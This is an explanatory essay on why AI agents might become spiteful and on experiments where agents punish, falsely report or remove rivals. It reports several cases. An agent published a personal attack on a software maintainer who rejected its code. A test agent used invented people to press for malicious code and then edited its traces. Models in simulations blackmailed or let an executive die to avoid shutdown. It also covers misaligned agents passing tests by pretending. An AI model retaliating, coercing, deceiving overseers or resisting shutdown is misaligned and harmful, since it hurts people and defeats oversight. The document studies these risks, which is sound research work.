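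One explanation is that spite works as a commitment device. If other agents in training can tell that an agent is willing to bear heavy losses in a fight, they may give in to its demands. The agent then earns higher scores, and training reinforces whatever made it that way, even if nobody intended this result. Economists have studied a similar process in evolution, in which agents pursue their own preferences while natural selection favours the preferences that lead to the most offspring. This process can favour spite in games like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. But Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection doesn't favour such preferences if other agents can't observe them.

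Spite can also improve an agent's rank, even if it doesn't change how anybody else behaves. Developers might train several agents together and keep only the one with the highest score. Suppose A is on course to score 10 and B to score 11. If A can give up 2 points to lower B's score by 4, it will win by 8 to 7, although both have done worse. After many rounds of this selection, an agent might come to value its opponents' losses for their own sake.

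The third route is imitation. A model trained to copy people who often retaliate when they have nothing to gain could come to value revenge, because that objective would fit the examples well. The same could happen if a model infers what people want from their choices or ratings. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, and a model could learn that mistake too.

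Finally, an agent might generalise badly from what it learned. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player cheats once, then punishes that player forever. If two agents in training both settle on this strategy, neither has a reason to cheat, so the punishment never happens and training cannot correct its harshness.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows how large the hidden difference could be. The table compares three responses to cheating, each harsh enough to deter B if A always notices. In training, where nobody cheats, all three earn A the same score. The last column shows how much A loses if a software bug later makes B cheat once, not counting the round in which B cheats.

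| A's response to cheating | A's score per round if nobody cheats | A's loss after one accidental cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat for two rounds, then cooperate | 3 | 3.42 |
| Cheat forever (grim trigger) | 3 | 18 |
| Eliminate B | 3 | 27 |

Training that rewarded only the score would not steer an agent towards the two-round punishment rather than elimination. It might even produce a harsher rule if that rule were simpler to learn. Macé and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that wanting to hurt cheaters is simpler for a network to represent than working out each time whether a punishment will benefit the agent.

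This is an argument about what could happen, and it depends on agents making no mistakes in training. Agents that are still learning often act at random, so they would sometimes cheat by accident, which would lower the scores of harsher strategies. The danger is greatest for offences that almost never come up in training, which probably include the most serious ones.

### What human revenge shows

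Macé and colleagues use human revenge as evidence that a disposition can outgrow its original purpose. Deterrence is a likely reason people evolved to be vengeful, but people don't seem to have it in mind when they take revenge. Their source is a 2019 review of revenge research by Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, people pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. People also take revenge in economic games when they know they won't meet the other player again. Vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others, which would be surprising if they took revenge to protect themselves.

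Some evidence suggests that people take revenge partly for what it will achieve. When researchers ask people why they took revenge, they mention deterrence, and they report feeling better if the revenge has changed something for the better. Jackson and colleagues, however, think these stated reasons are largely rationalisations that people come up with afterwards.

Human revenge may still be good at deterring. If people took revenge only when it would benefit them, their enemies could ignore them whenever it wouldn't. A person who retaliates against a stranger they will never meet again is doing what a binding commitment would make them do. So the behavior in the economic games could be a commitment working as it should, or a deterrent instinct that has spread to situations where it is useless. Disproportionate revenge is better evidence of the second explanation. Macé and colleagues give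 the example of religious traditions that condemn sinners to eternal torment, a much harsher penalty than we would expect from evolutionary pressures.

If an AI is trained on human writing and human ratings, either explanation is concerning, because the model could learn to retaliate without learning what usually restrains people, such as fear of the police or of losing friends.

### Making an agent less spiteful

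The proposed remedies follow from the four routes. Developers could change what training rewards by giving agents some credit for benefiting others, or by selecting them on their own scores rather than on whether they beat their rivals. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. This would address the problem with grim trigger because the agents would have to use their punishments.

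Developers can also change what agents train on. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing games that one side can win only at the other's expense with tasks that teach the same skills. This could interfere with some safety methods, such as Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers. Developers could also remove games like Chicken, filter spiteful examples out of the data, and instruct the people who provide demonstrations on how to behave in conflicts.

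Because agents still need to punish sometimes, developers have to tell a spiteful agent from one that punishes for good reasons. Macé and colleagues suggest automatically testing hypotheses about an agent's motives and examining its reasoning when it decides to punish. For trading agents, a developer could run A through thousands of simulated Fridays and vary whether B will return, whether anyone is watching and how much B would suffer. If A paid more for punishments that hurt B more, even when they could achieve nothing else, that would be strong evidence of spite. Retaliation of a fixed size could just as well come from a commitment built in on purpose.

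The main worry about these remedies is that a less spiteful agent may be easier to exploit. B can offer A worse terms or cheat on the last day if it knows that A doesn't care about revenge. This would be especially bad if A shared human values and B didn't. Macé and colleagues reply that other agents probably won't react much to a change in A's spitefulness, because they may not know how A's developers trained it or may have already settled on their own commitments. The remedies are also most likely to matter when alignment has failed, and in that case the agent that becomes easier to exploit doesn't share human goals anyway.

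The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that training might select for spite as a commitment device. Spite works as a commitment device only if other agents notice how spiteful A is and respond to it, in which case making A less spiteful will put it at some disadvantage. If other agents don't respond to A's spite, one of the four reasons to expect spite largely disappears, though the other three remain. Macé and colleagues conclude only that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

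A could avoid much of this trade-off by lodging a deposit, as described earlier, which makes its threat credible without giving it any wish to see B suffer. A would also have no reason to punish B more than the terms require. Both agents must trust an institution to hold the money, so a deposit would suit trading agents on an exchange better than AI systems in an open conflict.

### Would the remedies last?

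Macé and colleagues focus on an agent's preferences because they expect the agent to protect them. Further training may remove a habit, but an agent that doesn't want revenge has no reason to start wanting it, unless it decides to change its own goals in the way Miller and colleagues describe. So if developers could prevent spite early on, the benefit might last even if they failed to give the agent the goals they intended.

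It is unclear whether developers can influence one part of an agent's goals after losing control of the rest. The final goals may depend heavily on the course of training. The agent might first pick up rough motivations that earn it reward, such as harming rivals in certain situations, and these might later settle into a more coherent goal. To prevent spite, developers would then have to predict which motivations their training will produce and how those will combine. Macé and colleagues say they would give up this line of work if research showed that either prediction was impossible.

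The other possibility is that the course of training hardly matters, and the result depends only on what the training rewards and which solutions are easiest for neural networks to learn. Rewarding agents for beating one another would then directly cause spite, and developers could reduce it by rewarding something else. That remedy fails if the agent has acquired a different goal and is only pretending to share the one its developers intended. Such an agent would behave well on any test for spite it recognised.

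Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned systems. They recommend further work mainly because nothing known about alignment rules it out and some of the remedies would take little effort. Selecting agents by their own scores, for example, might require little more than a change to how developers rank them. It would be worth doing even if alignment succeeded, since an agent that gives up resources to hurt its rivals wastes what its owner could have used.

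## What do AI systems do when they can punish or remove rivals?

Programs that learn by trial and error were punishing and removing rivals in experiments before language models could play such games. For *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing programs learn from their profits in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. Its rival then cut its price too, and the two gradually returned to their old prices over several periods. The program that cut first usually lost more in the price war than it had gained from its price cut.

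This is limited punishment, much like the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model, and nobody designed the programs to do it. But neither program could drive the other out of the market, so we can't tell whether they would have chosen a price war over removing their rival.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues trained two agents to gather apples in a small grid world. Each agent could fire a beam that, after two hits, removed the other from the game for a short time. Hitting a rival earned nothing in itself, but removing it let the shooter gather apples without competition. The agents learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly and a removed rival stayed away for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

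In the cost model, v was negative throughout because each agent only took apples the other could have had. The rival's absence was worth more when apples were scarce. This was temporary removal for gain rather than punishment, since the agents weren't responding to an offence. They also had no milder option.

Language models have since shown similar behaviour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents settled on prices high enough to harm consumers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier set of prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile groups, where doing so badly hurt their results.

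Calvano's programs learned to retaliate over a very large number of rounds because retaliation was profitable. A language model's behaviour in a game that may last only ten or fifteen rounds reflects habits from its training, so it is weaker evidence that punishment benefits the model.

### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would spend their own resources to get others to cooperate. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, which multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. In one group, members could then spend tokens from a separate budget to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.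 The other group had no rewards or punishments.

Punishment could be very effective in this game. If all seven agents joined the group with sanctions, an agent that kept its 20 tokens instead of contributing them would gain about 15.4. But it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token to punish it. To create the same incentive with rewards alone, the group would have to give each full contributor about 16 tokens every round.

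People playing a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished. GPT-4o almost never punished, and Llama 3.3 70B punished about once for every 17 rewards. The most punitive model, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, gave 0.88 punishments for every reward.

Llama still contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed, and it chose the group with sanctions over 99 percent of the time. Perhaps the threat of punishment worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, or perhaps Llama would have contributed anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

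Models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less. One of them, o1-mini, joined the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. It may have been avoiding punishment, although for models whose cooperation collapsed, the stated reason for choosing a group was often its simpler rules. At its highest setting, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run, but it resembles that of the human experiment by Dreber and colleagues, in which the people who punished most tended to earn least.

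No agent in this experiment could remove another. The researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round, so an agent couldn't build a reputation or pursue a repeat offender. They deliberately gave the models no goal. The main patterns held for Llama and o1-mini when the researchers changed the payoffs or retold the game as a story. The experiment ran between January and March 2025, so all the models are now several generations old.

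In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, on the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. Groups of four played ten rounds, and in one version each agent could pay a token to take three from another. This option had raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

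The models often punished the wrong agents too. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. Teo cautions that this pattern was unstable. The agents also showed no sign of retaliating, since receiving punishment in one round had almost no correlation with giving it in the next.

The prompts may explain much of this. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, but none of the contribution prompts there mentions that punishment may follow or lists penalties from earlier rounds. With the prompts as printed, an agent could notice a penalty only as an unexplained drop in its earnings. The prompt that asks whom to punish shows only the current round's contributions, so an agent that wanted to retaliate would have had little information to act on. This makes the experiment weak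 evidence that language models ignore punishment. The evidence is weaker still because the software recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment.

When the prompt in Teo's experiments announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested. It evidently wasn't reasoning backwards from the end, as the chain store and its rivals do in Selten's paradox. But Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did cheat in the last round. Threats that depend on future dealings may therefore become less reliable near a known end date as models improve.

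### How AI agents respond to penalties

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), AI agents received penalties instead of imposing them. Ten language models played investors in a simulated social media market. In each round, an agent read about a real event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. It earned karma, a score based on upvotes and downvotes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The simulation usually gave these the highest potential karma but removed 30 percent of them. Agents were told that harmful memes might be removed, but not how likely this was.

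In a second version, the researchers told each agent that it could stay in the market only if it reached a financial target. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose from 39 to 61 percent. The models did this from the first round, rather than gradually as losses built up.

Sakib and colleagues report that agents kept making harmful choices at elevated rates in the rounds after a removal, and conclude that moderation didn't deter them. The penalty appears to have removed the meme but left the agent in the market, so the agent could learn from the removal and try something else.

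The agents did respond to the threat of elimination, however. Sakib and colleagues attribute the rise in harmful choices mainly to the rule that eliminated agents for earning too little, rather than to the rewards or the threatening language. The agents faced elimination for missing the earnings target but a much milder penalty for causing harm. This is a version of Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence, because an agent that expects to lose its place in the market has little reason to worry about losing one post.

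Some agents may also have thought harmful memes were worth the risk of removal. If so, they were often wrong, because six of the ten models earned lower returns under pressure, and more ethical agents did better overall when agents competed directly. The agents had to guess how often the simulation removed harmful memes, and a removal should have helped them estimate this. But high rates of harm after a removal are hard to interpret without comparing each agent with its own earlier behaviour. Agents that often choose harmful memes also have more of them removed, so they would make up much of the group that had memes removed even if each removal made them slightly more careful.

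A follow-up test suggests that an agent doesn't need a personal stake to take such risks. When three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they chose harmful memes about 9 points more often and mentioned the harm more often in their reasoning. Punishing an agent that cares mainly about its client's results might achieve little.

The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than those in the public goods experiments. None of them could punish or remove a rival. The designers also made profit conflict with good conduct, so the size of the effect depends on how much karma they gave to harmful memes.

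### Threats in simulated crises

The experiments so far leave out explicit threats between opponents. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. They played 21 crises with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action. These didn't have to match, so the model could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

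Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although models under pressure sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne also found that conflict sped up when both sides considered each other credible. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

The rules of the game partly explain this result, which is surprising if credible threats are supposed to deter. Both sides moved at the same time, so a model that expected an attack had reason to attack in the same turn instead of waiting. Every game also had a winner, decided by knockout in 86 percent of games and by the final balance between the two sides in the rest. A model that gave in to a threat could therefore expect to lose, so it had little reason to comply.

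Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at the deadline. This pattern is consistent with the theory of repeated games. But these win rates come from only a dozen games per model, and the scenarios also differed in what was at stake.

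*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results with single multiple-choice questions. It tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying the countries and wording. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7.

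Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other model, but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 percent. A model that advises against escalation this often in a questionnaire might still refuse to back down in a game it is trying to win. The benchmark can't test whether a model would carry out its threats, because it has no opponent to defy them.

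The answers were also inconsistent and depended heavily on details. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three became more likely to choose nuclear options after the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. One scenario or one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model is aggressive.

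Newer models have replaced all three of those in Payne's games. The benchmark tested a similar generation, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Getting rivals removed

Ye and Steinhardt gave agents a way to get rid of their rivals completely. They ran simulations in three settings:

- **Advertising.** Between 16 and 64 agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users.
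- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents took fish from a shared lake, where the stock grew back unless they caught too many.

Agents could report each other for breaking their setting's rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising or a duty to fish sustainably. In the basic version, any report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Reporting was free, and nobody checked whether reports were true.

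Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. To create some of them, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025, on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. These examples had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots, fishing or reporting. The good agents in these simulations had the same amount of extra training, but on good advice and secure code.

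In the advertising and chatbot settings, a much higher share of the bad agents' reports were false, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reported a competitor while reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition." But when these bad agents managed a fishery, most of their reports were accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt think the bad agents were adapting to their incentives. An advertiser competes for votes with both honest and dishonest rivals, so it gains by removing either. In the fishery, a rival that takes 100 fish a round does more damage than one that takes 20, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the worst offender.

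The software that judged violations flagged about 55 percent of agents in the fishery and 56 percent in the chatbot setting, where false reports were common. A larger share of guilty agents therefore probably doesn't explain why accusations were more often correct in the fishery, which makes the explanation based on incentives more plausible. But the difference could also arise because agents in the fishery could see exactly how many fish each rival had caught, while a misleading answer from a chatbot is harder to recognise.

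Bad agents filed false reports about as often in larger groups, although they gained much less from each removal. When 16 advertisers share 64 votes, removing one raises the average for the rest from 4 votes to about 4.27. With 64 advertisers, it rises from 1 to only about 1.02. But even the smaller gain was worth having because reporting was free. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest that the models may not have been sophisticated enough to adjust to the amount of competition.

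A few bad agents threatened others with removal. In the fishery, some threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them. In the advertising setting, some tried to intimidate rivals or recruit other agents to report someone. These messages were rare, but they are examples of coercion by agents that had not been told to threaten anyone.

#### How the prompts affected reporting

The researchers also created bad actors with prompts instead of fine-tuning. One prompt told the agent to win at all costs. A second also hinted that it could use the rules to remove competitors, and a third told it to do so by filing reports. In the advertising and chatbot settings, agents with the first prompt filed only modestly more false reports than good agents. Prompted agents in these settings approached the level of the fine-tuned agents only when the prompt suggested abusing the system.

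In the fishery, by contrast, even the first prompt led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. This prompt told each agent that ethical considerations only slowed it down and that its rivals would "be eliminated as you dominate the environment". The result shows that agents will follow such instructions, but it is weak evidence of what they would do without them.

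The fine-tuned agents had no such prompt, so their false reports are better evidence of a tendency that came from training. When the researchers doubled the fine-tuning examples from 10,000 to 20,000 in the advertising setting, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones. The main results also held for another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

Even these agents got some encouragement to report. In all the prompts, the researchers stated that every agent had a responsibility to report violations. In the chatbot setting, they also asked agents to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether to report their last opponent, because agents had rarely considered reporting in early trials. Reporting was also the only sanction available, so an agent that would have preferred to fine or suspend a rival could not do so.

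### Removing false accusers or discounting them

Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make reporting harder to abuse. They kept removal as the penalty for breaking a rule, but used a small language model to check accusations. They also tried different ways of dealing with agents whose reports failed the check. The table shows how well each system separated rule-breakers from other agents when the bad actors were fine-tuned. A higher score is better, and removing agents at random would score 1.

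| How the system handles reports | Consequence of a false report for the accuser | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every target | None | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks every report | None | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks every report | Removal | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Gives less weight to unreliable accusers | Loss of credibility | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Gives less weight to unreliable accusers | Loss of credibility that grows with each false report | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

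The system with growing penalties gives each agent a credibility score based on its record. If *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed, the score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, which is just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. One false report lowers its score to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, it needs 6 accurate reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three.

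Growing penalties stop an agent from offsetting many false reports with accurate ones. Under the simpler credibility system, two accurate reports make up for each false one, so an agent could make 100 false accusations in 300 reports and still end with its original score. With growing penalties, it could make only nine false accusations in the same number of reports.

The system with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of three settings and four kinds of bad actor, and it beat the basic system of instant removal in all 12. It still removed agents for breaking the rules, so this isn't evidence that milder penalties for rule-breaking work better than removal.

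For false accusations, however, the experiment does let us compare removing offenders with a limited penalty. A growing loss of credibility did better than removal in seven of the 12 combinations, including all three with fine-tuned agents. Removal did better in the other five, where the prompt had always encouraged agents to abuse the reporting system.

Based on the cost model, this may be because removing an accuser can permanently deprive the group of a useful member. A good agent sometimes makes an honest mistake, and the small model that checks reports also makes mistakes. The group loses much less if most false reports come from agents determined to abuse the system. Designers might therefore do well to start with limited penalties and keep removal for agents with a clear record of abuse.

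Ye and Steinhardt say that a credibility system deters abuse, but deterrence probably contributed little here. The agents' instructions said that a report could get its target banned but mentioned no consequence for a false accuser. Agents also received no direct feedback about which reports had passed the check. The system could still work by giving less weight to unreliable accusers, whether or not they knew, which in Shavell's terms is closer to incapacitation than deterrence.

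### Offering agents both options

None of these experiments let an agent choose between punishing and removing the same opponent when both options had similar downsides. Payne's simulation comes closest, since a model could choose a limited attack or an all-out one, but those options also differed in how likely they were to win the game and what retaliation they might provoke. Ye and Steinhardt compared removing false accusers with a milder penalty, but they chose between the two themselves as the system's designers. They suggest that future work test penalizing agents with temporary suspensions or limits on how often they can act.

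To find out whether agents ever spare an opponent because it could be useful, researchers need a setting where opponents can be useful. Adding a suspension button to their advertising setting wouldn't reveal much, because an advertiser gains nothing from its rivals' presence. An agent that cares only about votes should always prefer permanent removal to suspension at the same price.

Researchers could adapt the public goods game that Teo used, where a member who contributes all 20 tokens adds 8 to the earnings of each of the others. Suppose one member contributes nothing and also costs each of the others 2 tokens a round. Another agent can either fine this member once or remove it permanently, at the same cost. Removing the member saves the agent 2 tokens a round. If the member instead responds to a fine by ending the harm and contributing all 20 tokens, the agent saves those 2 tokens and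 gains 8 more each round.

An agent maximising its earnings should then choose the fine if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the member will reform. The researchers could state that chance in the prompt, vary it from zero to 100 percent, and record when each model switches from removal to the fine. They could also tell the agent that the game is about to end, or that the member might retaliate, to see whether its choice changes. If an agent still chose removal when the member had an 80 percent chance of reforming, with several rounds left and no risk of retaliation, the aim of maximising earnings wouldn't explain the choice.

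## Have AI agents retaliated against people?

Harm by an AI agent counts as retaliation here if it comes after something the target did, the agent aims it at that target, and neither the agent's task nor an instruction explains it. An agent that harms someone who gets in its way may instead be following an order, or the harm may be a by-product of its work.

Even then, the agent may want a concession rather than revenge, which would make the harm coercion. A coercer, unlike an agent seeking revenge, has reason to hold some harm back and to stop once it gets its way. The agent may also be imitating the way people quarrel in its training text. Imitation would explain where the behaviour came from without ruling out a motive. But if the agent is only imitating, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles a human quarrel, and hardly at all on what the harm would achieve.

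### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The best-known possible case of an AI agent retaliating against a person is from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, had found a small way to speed up its code and left the change for a beginner to make. He explains in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project sets such tasks aside to teach new programmers. Writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have.

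An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change instead. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permission to use tools and accounts. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Rathbun then searched his past contributions and published a 1,100-word attack on him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the next day that it had also posted a link to the attack under the closed request.

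Rathbun's main complaint was that Shambaugh was being hypocritical. Matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speedup from Shambaugh, but he rejected Rathbun's 36 percent speedup without reviewing the code. Rathbun attributed the rejection to ego and insecurity. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun called the attack a "counterattack". It listed "fight back" among its lessons and planned to see whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

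Rathbun then apologised in a third post, dated the same day as the other two. In the copy saved by Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), Rathbun wrote that it had "crossed a line", that its response was "personal and unfair", and that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. But the attack stayed online after the apology, and Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects.

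The attack clearly followed something Shambaugh did, and Rathbun aimed it at him. Whether the task or an instruction explains the attack depends on what the human operator had told the agent.

### What the operator had told it

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Rathbun's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers share their code.

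According to the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator mostly sent Rathbun replies of five to ten words, such as an instruction to answer a comment without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not". When Rathbun passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional".

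Rathbun's job therefore included posting about the rejected code, but not searching a maintainer's history for material to use against him. Rathbun also had a personality file, which it read at the start of every session. The file described it as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions and push back against bullying. It included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be obnoxious. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to get a model to behave badly.

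The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, and OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, so Rathbun may have added it. That would strengthen the case for retaliation, because the agent would have been following a rule it had given itself. If the operator wrote the line, the attack looks partly like the agent followed an instruction too zealously. Shambaugh found signs of both authors, since some lines have spelling mistakes that look human and others read like AI writing.

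Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that Rathbun acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a person was posing as an AI. Activity data he published before the operator came forward show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming about eight hours in. The posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

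This is good evidence that software wrote the attack, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. The operator could have sent a one-line order at any point in those 59 hours, and Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub. One reader of his blog thought the attack was too different in tone from Rathbun's other posts and suspected that a person was using the agent for role-play. But Rathbun apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone who just wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they rest on his own judgement.

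### Revenge, pressure or a copied quarrel

Shambaugh believes Rathbun was trying to shame him into accepting its code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Rathbun's plans partly support this interpretation, since the agent intended to watch how Shambaugh responded and to consider appealing to the other maintainers if he didn't give way.

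But the attack was badly designed as coercion. Rathbun published everything at once and kept nothing back as a threat. It also boasted of creating a "permanent public record", so Shambaugh had no reason to think that giving in would end the harm. Giving in might not even have got the code accepted, because the maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth adding.

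The attack might have worked better as general deterrence, because a maintainer who had read about Shambaugh might hesitate before rejecting an agent's code. Rathbun planned to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The post hurt Shambaugh. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He also spent hours that day writing a reply.

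Rathbun gave up very little to do this. It had no job or friendships to lose, and Shambaugh had no obvious way to retaliate against an anonymous program that its operator could copy or rename. Writing a blog post, which takes an agent a few minutes, is much weaker evidence of a wish to punish than giving up money, as people did in the experiments described earlier.

The apology is also evidence against a lasting wish to hurt Shambaugh. If Rathbun had valued his losses for their own sake, it would have had little reason to take his side in public. It may have apologised only because the operator told it to be more professional, but in that case one mild remark was enough to end its hostility. Its memory also consisted of files that it read each session, so a grudge could have lasted between sessions only if it was written in those files.

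Imitation fits the whole sequence fairly well. After being rejected, Rathbun complained, talked of war and then listed lessons learned, much as people do in online arguments. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that the program has no feelings to hurt and was responding the way it had seen others respond on the internet. That could be true, but the attack was still retaliatory in its effects, and imitation doesn't settle whether Rathbun would have behaved differently if it had expected to gain nothing.

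Somebody could investigate this by giving the same personality file to new agents and rejecting their code. In some runs, the maintainer could reconsider, while in others the decision would be final and nobody else would read the agent's reply. If agents still attacked when the decision was final, it would be hard to explain the attacks as coercion. But we might not learn much about Rathbun itself, because its operator switched between models from several companies and it isn't clear which one wrote the post.

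Rathbun probably retaliated, with some hope of changing Shambaugh's mind. There is little evidence that it wanted revenge for its own sake.

### Pressure in the service of a task

In July 2026, another agent met resistance from an open-source maintainer and behaved quite differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

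When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI doesn't describe any attempt to punish the maintainer for refusing. This makes sense for an agent whose only goal was to get its code approved, since a public attack would have drawn more attention to what it was doing.

The agent also began the pressure to win approval, not in response to something the maintainer had done. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The episode therefore doesn't meet the test for retaliation. It isn't a clear case of coercion either, because the agent relied on fake supporters and AISI reports no threat of harm.

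AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents start behaving like this.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

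A firm refusal gives an agent a reason to try something else if it is only trying to finish a task, but it may provoke an agent that retaliates.

### Blackmail and the cancelled alert

Some of the most widely discussed evidence of AI agents harming people comes from simulations that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic put models from several developers in fictional workplaces and called the harmful behaviour it found "agentic misalignment". A model facing shutdown could blackmail an executive in one scenario and, in another, let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

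The first option is coercion, and the second is elimination. But they appeared in separate scenarios, so no model chose between them, and a difference in how often models took each wouldn't show which they preferred.

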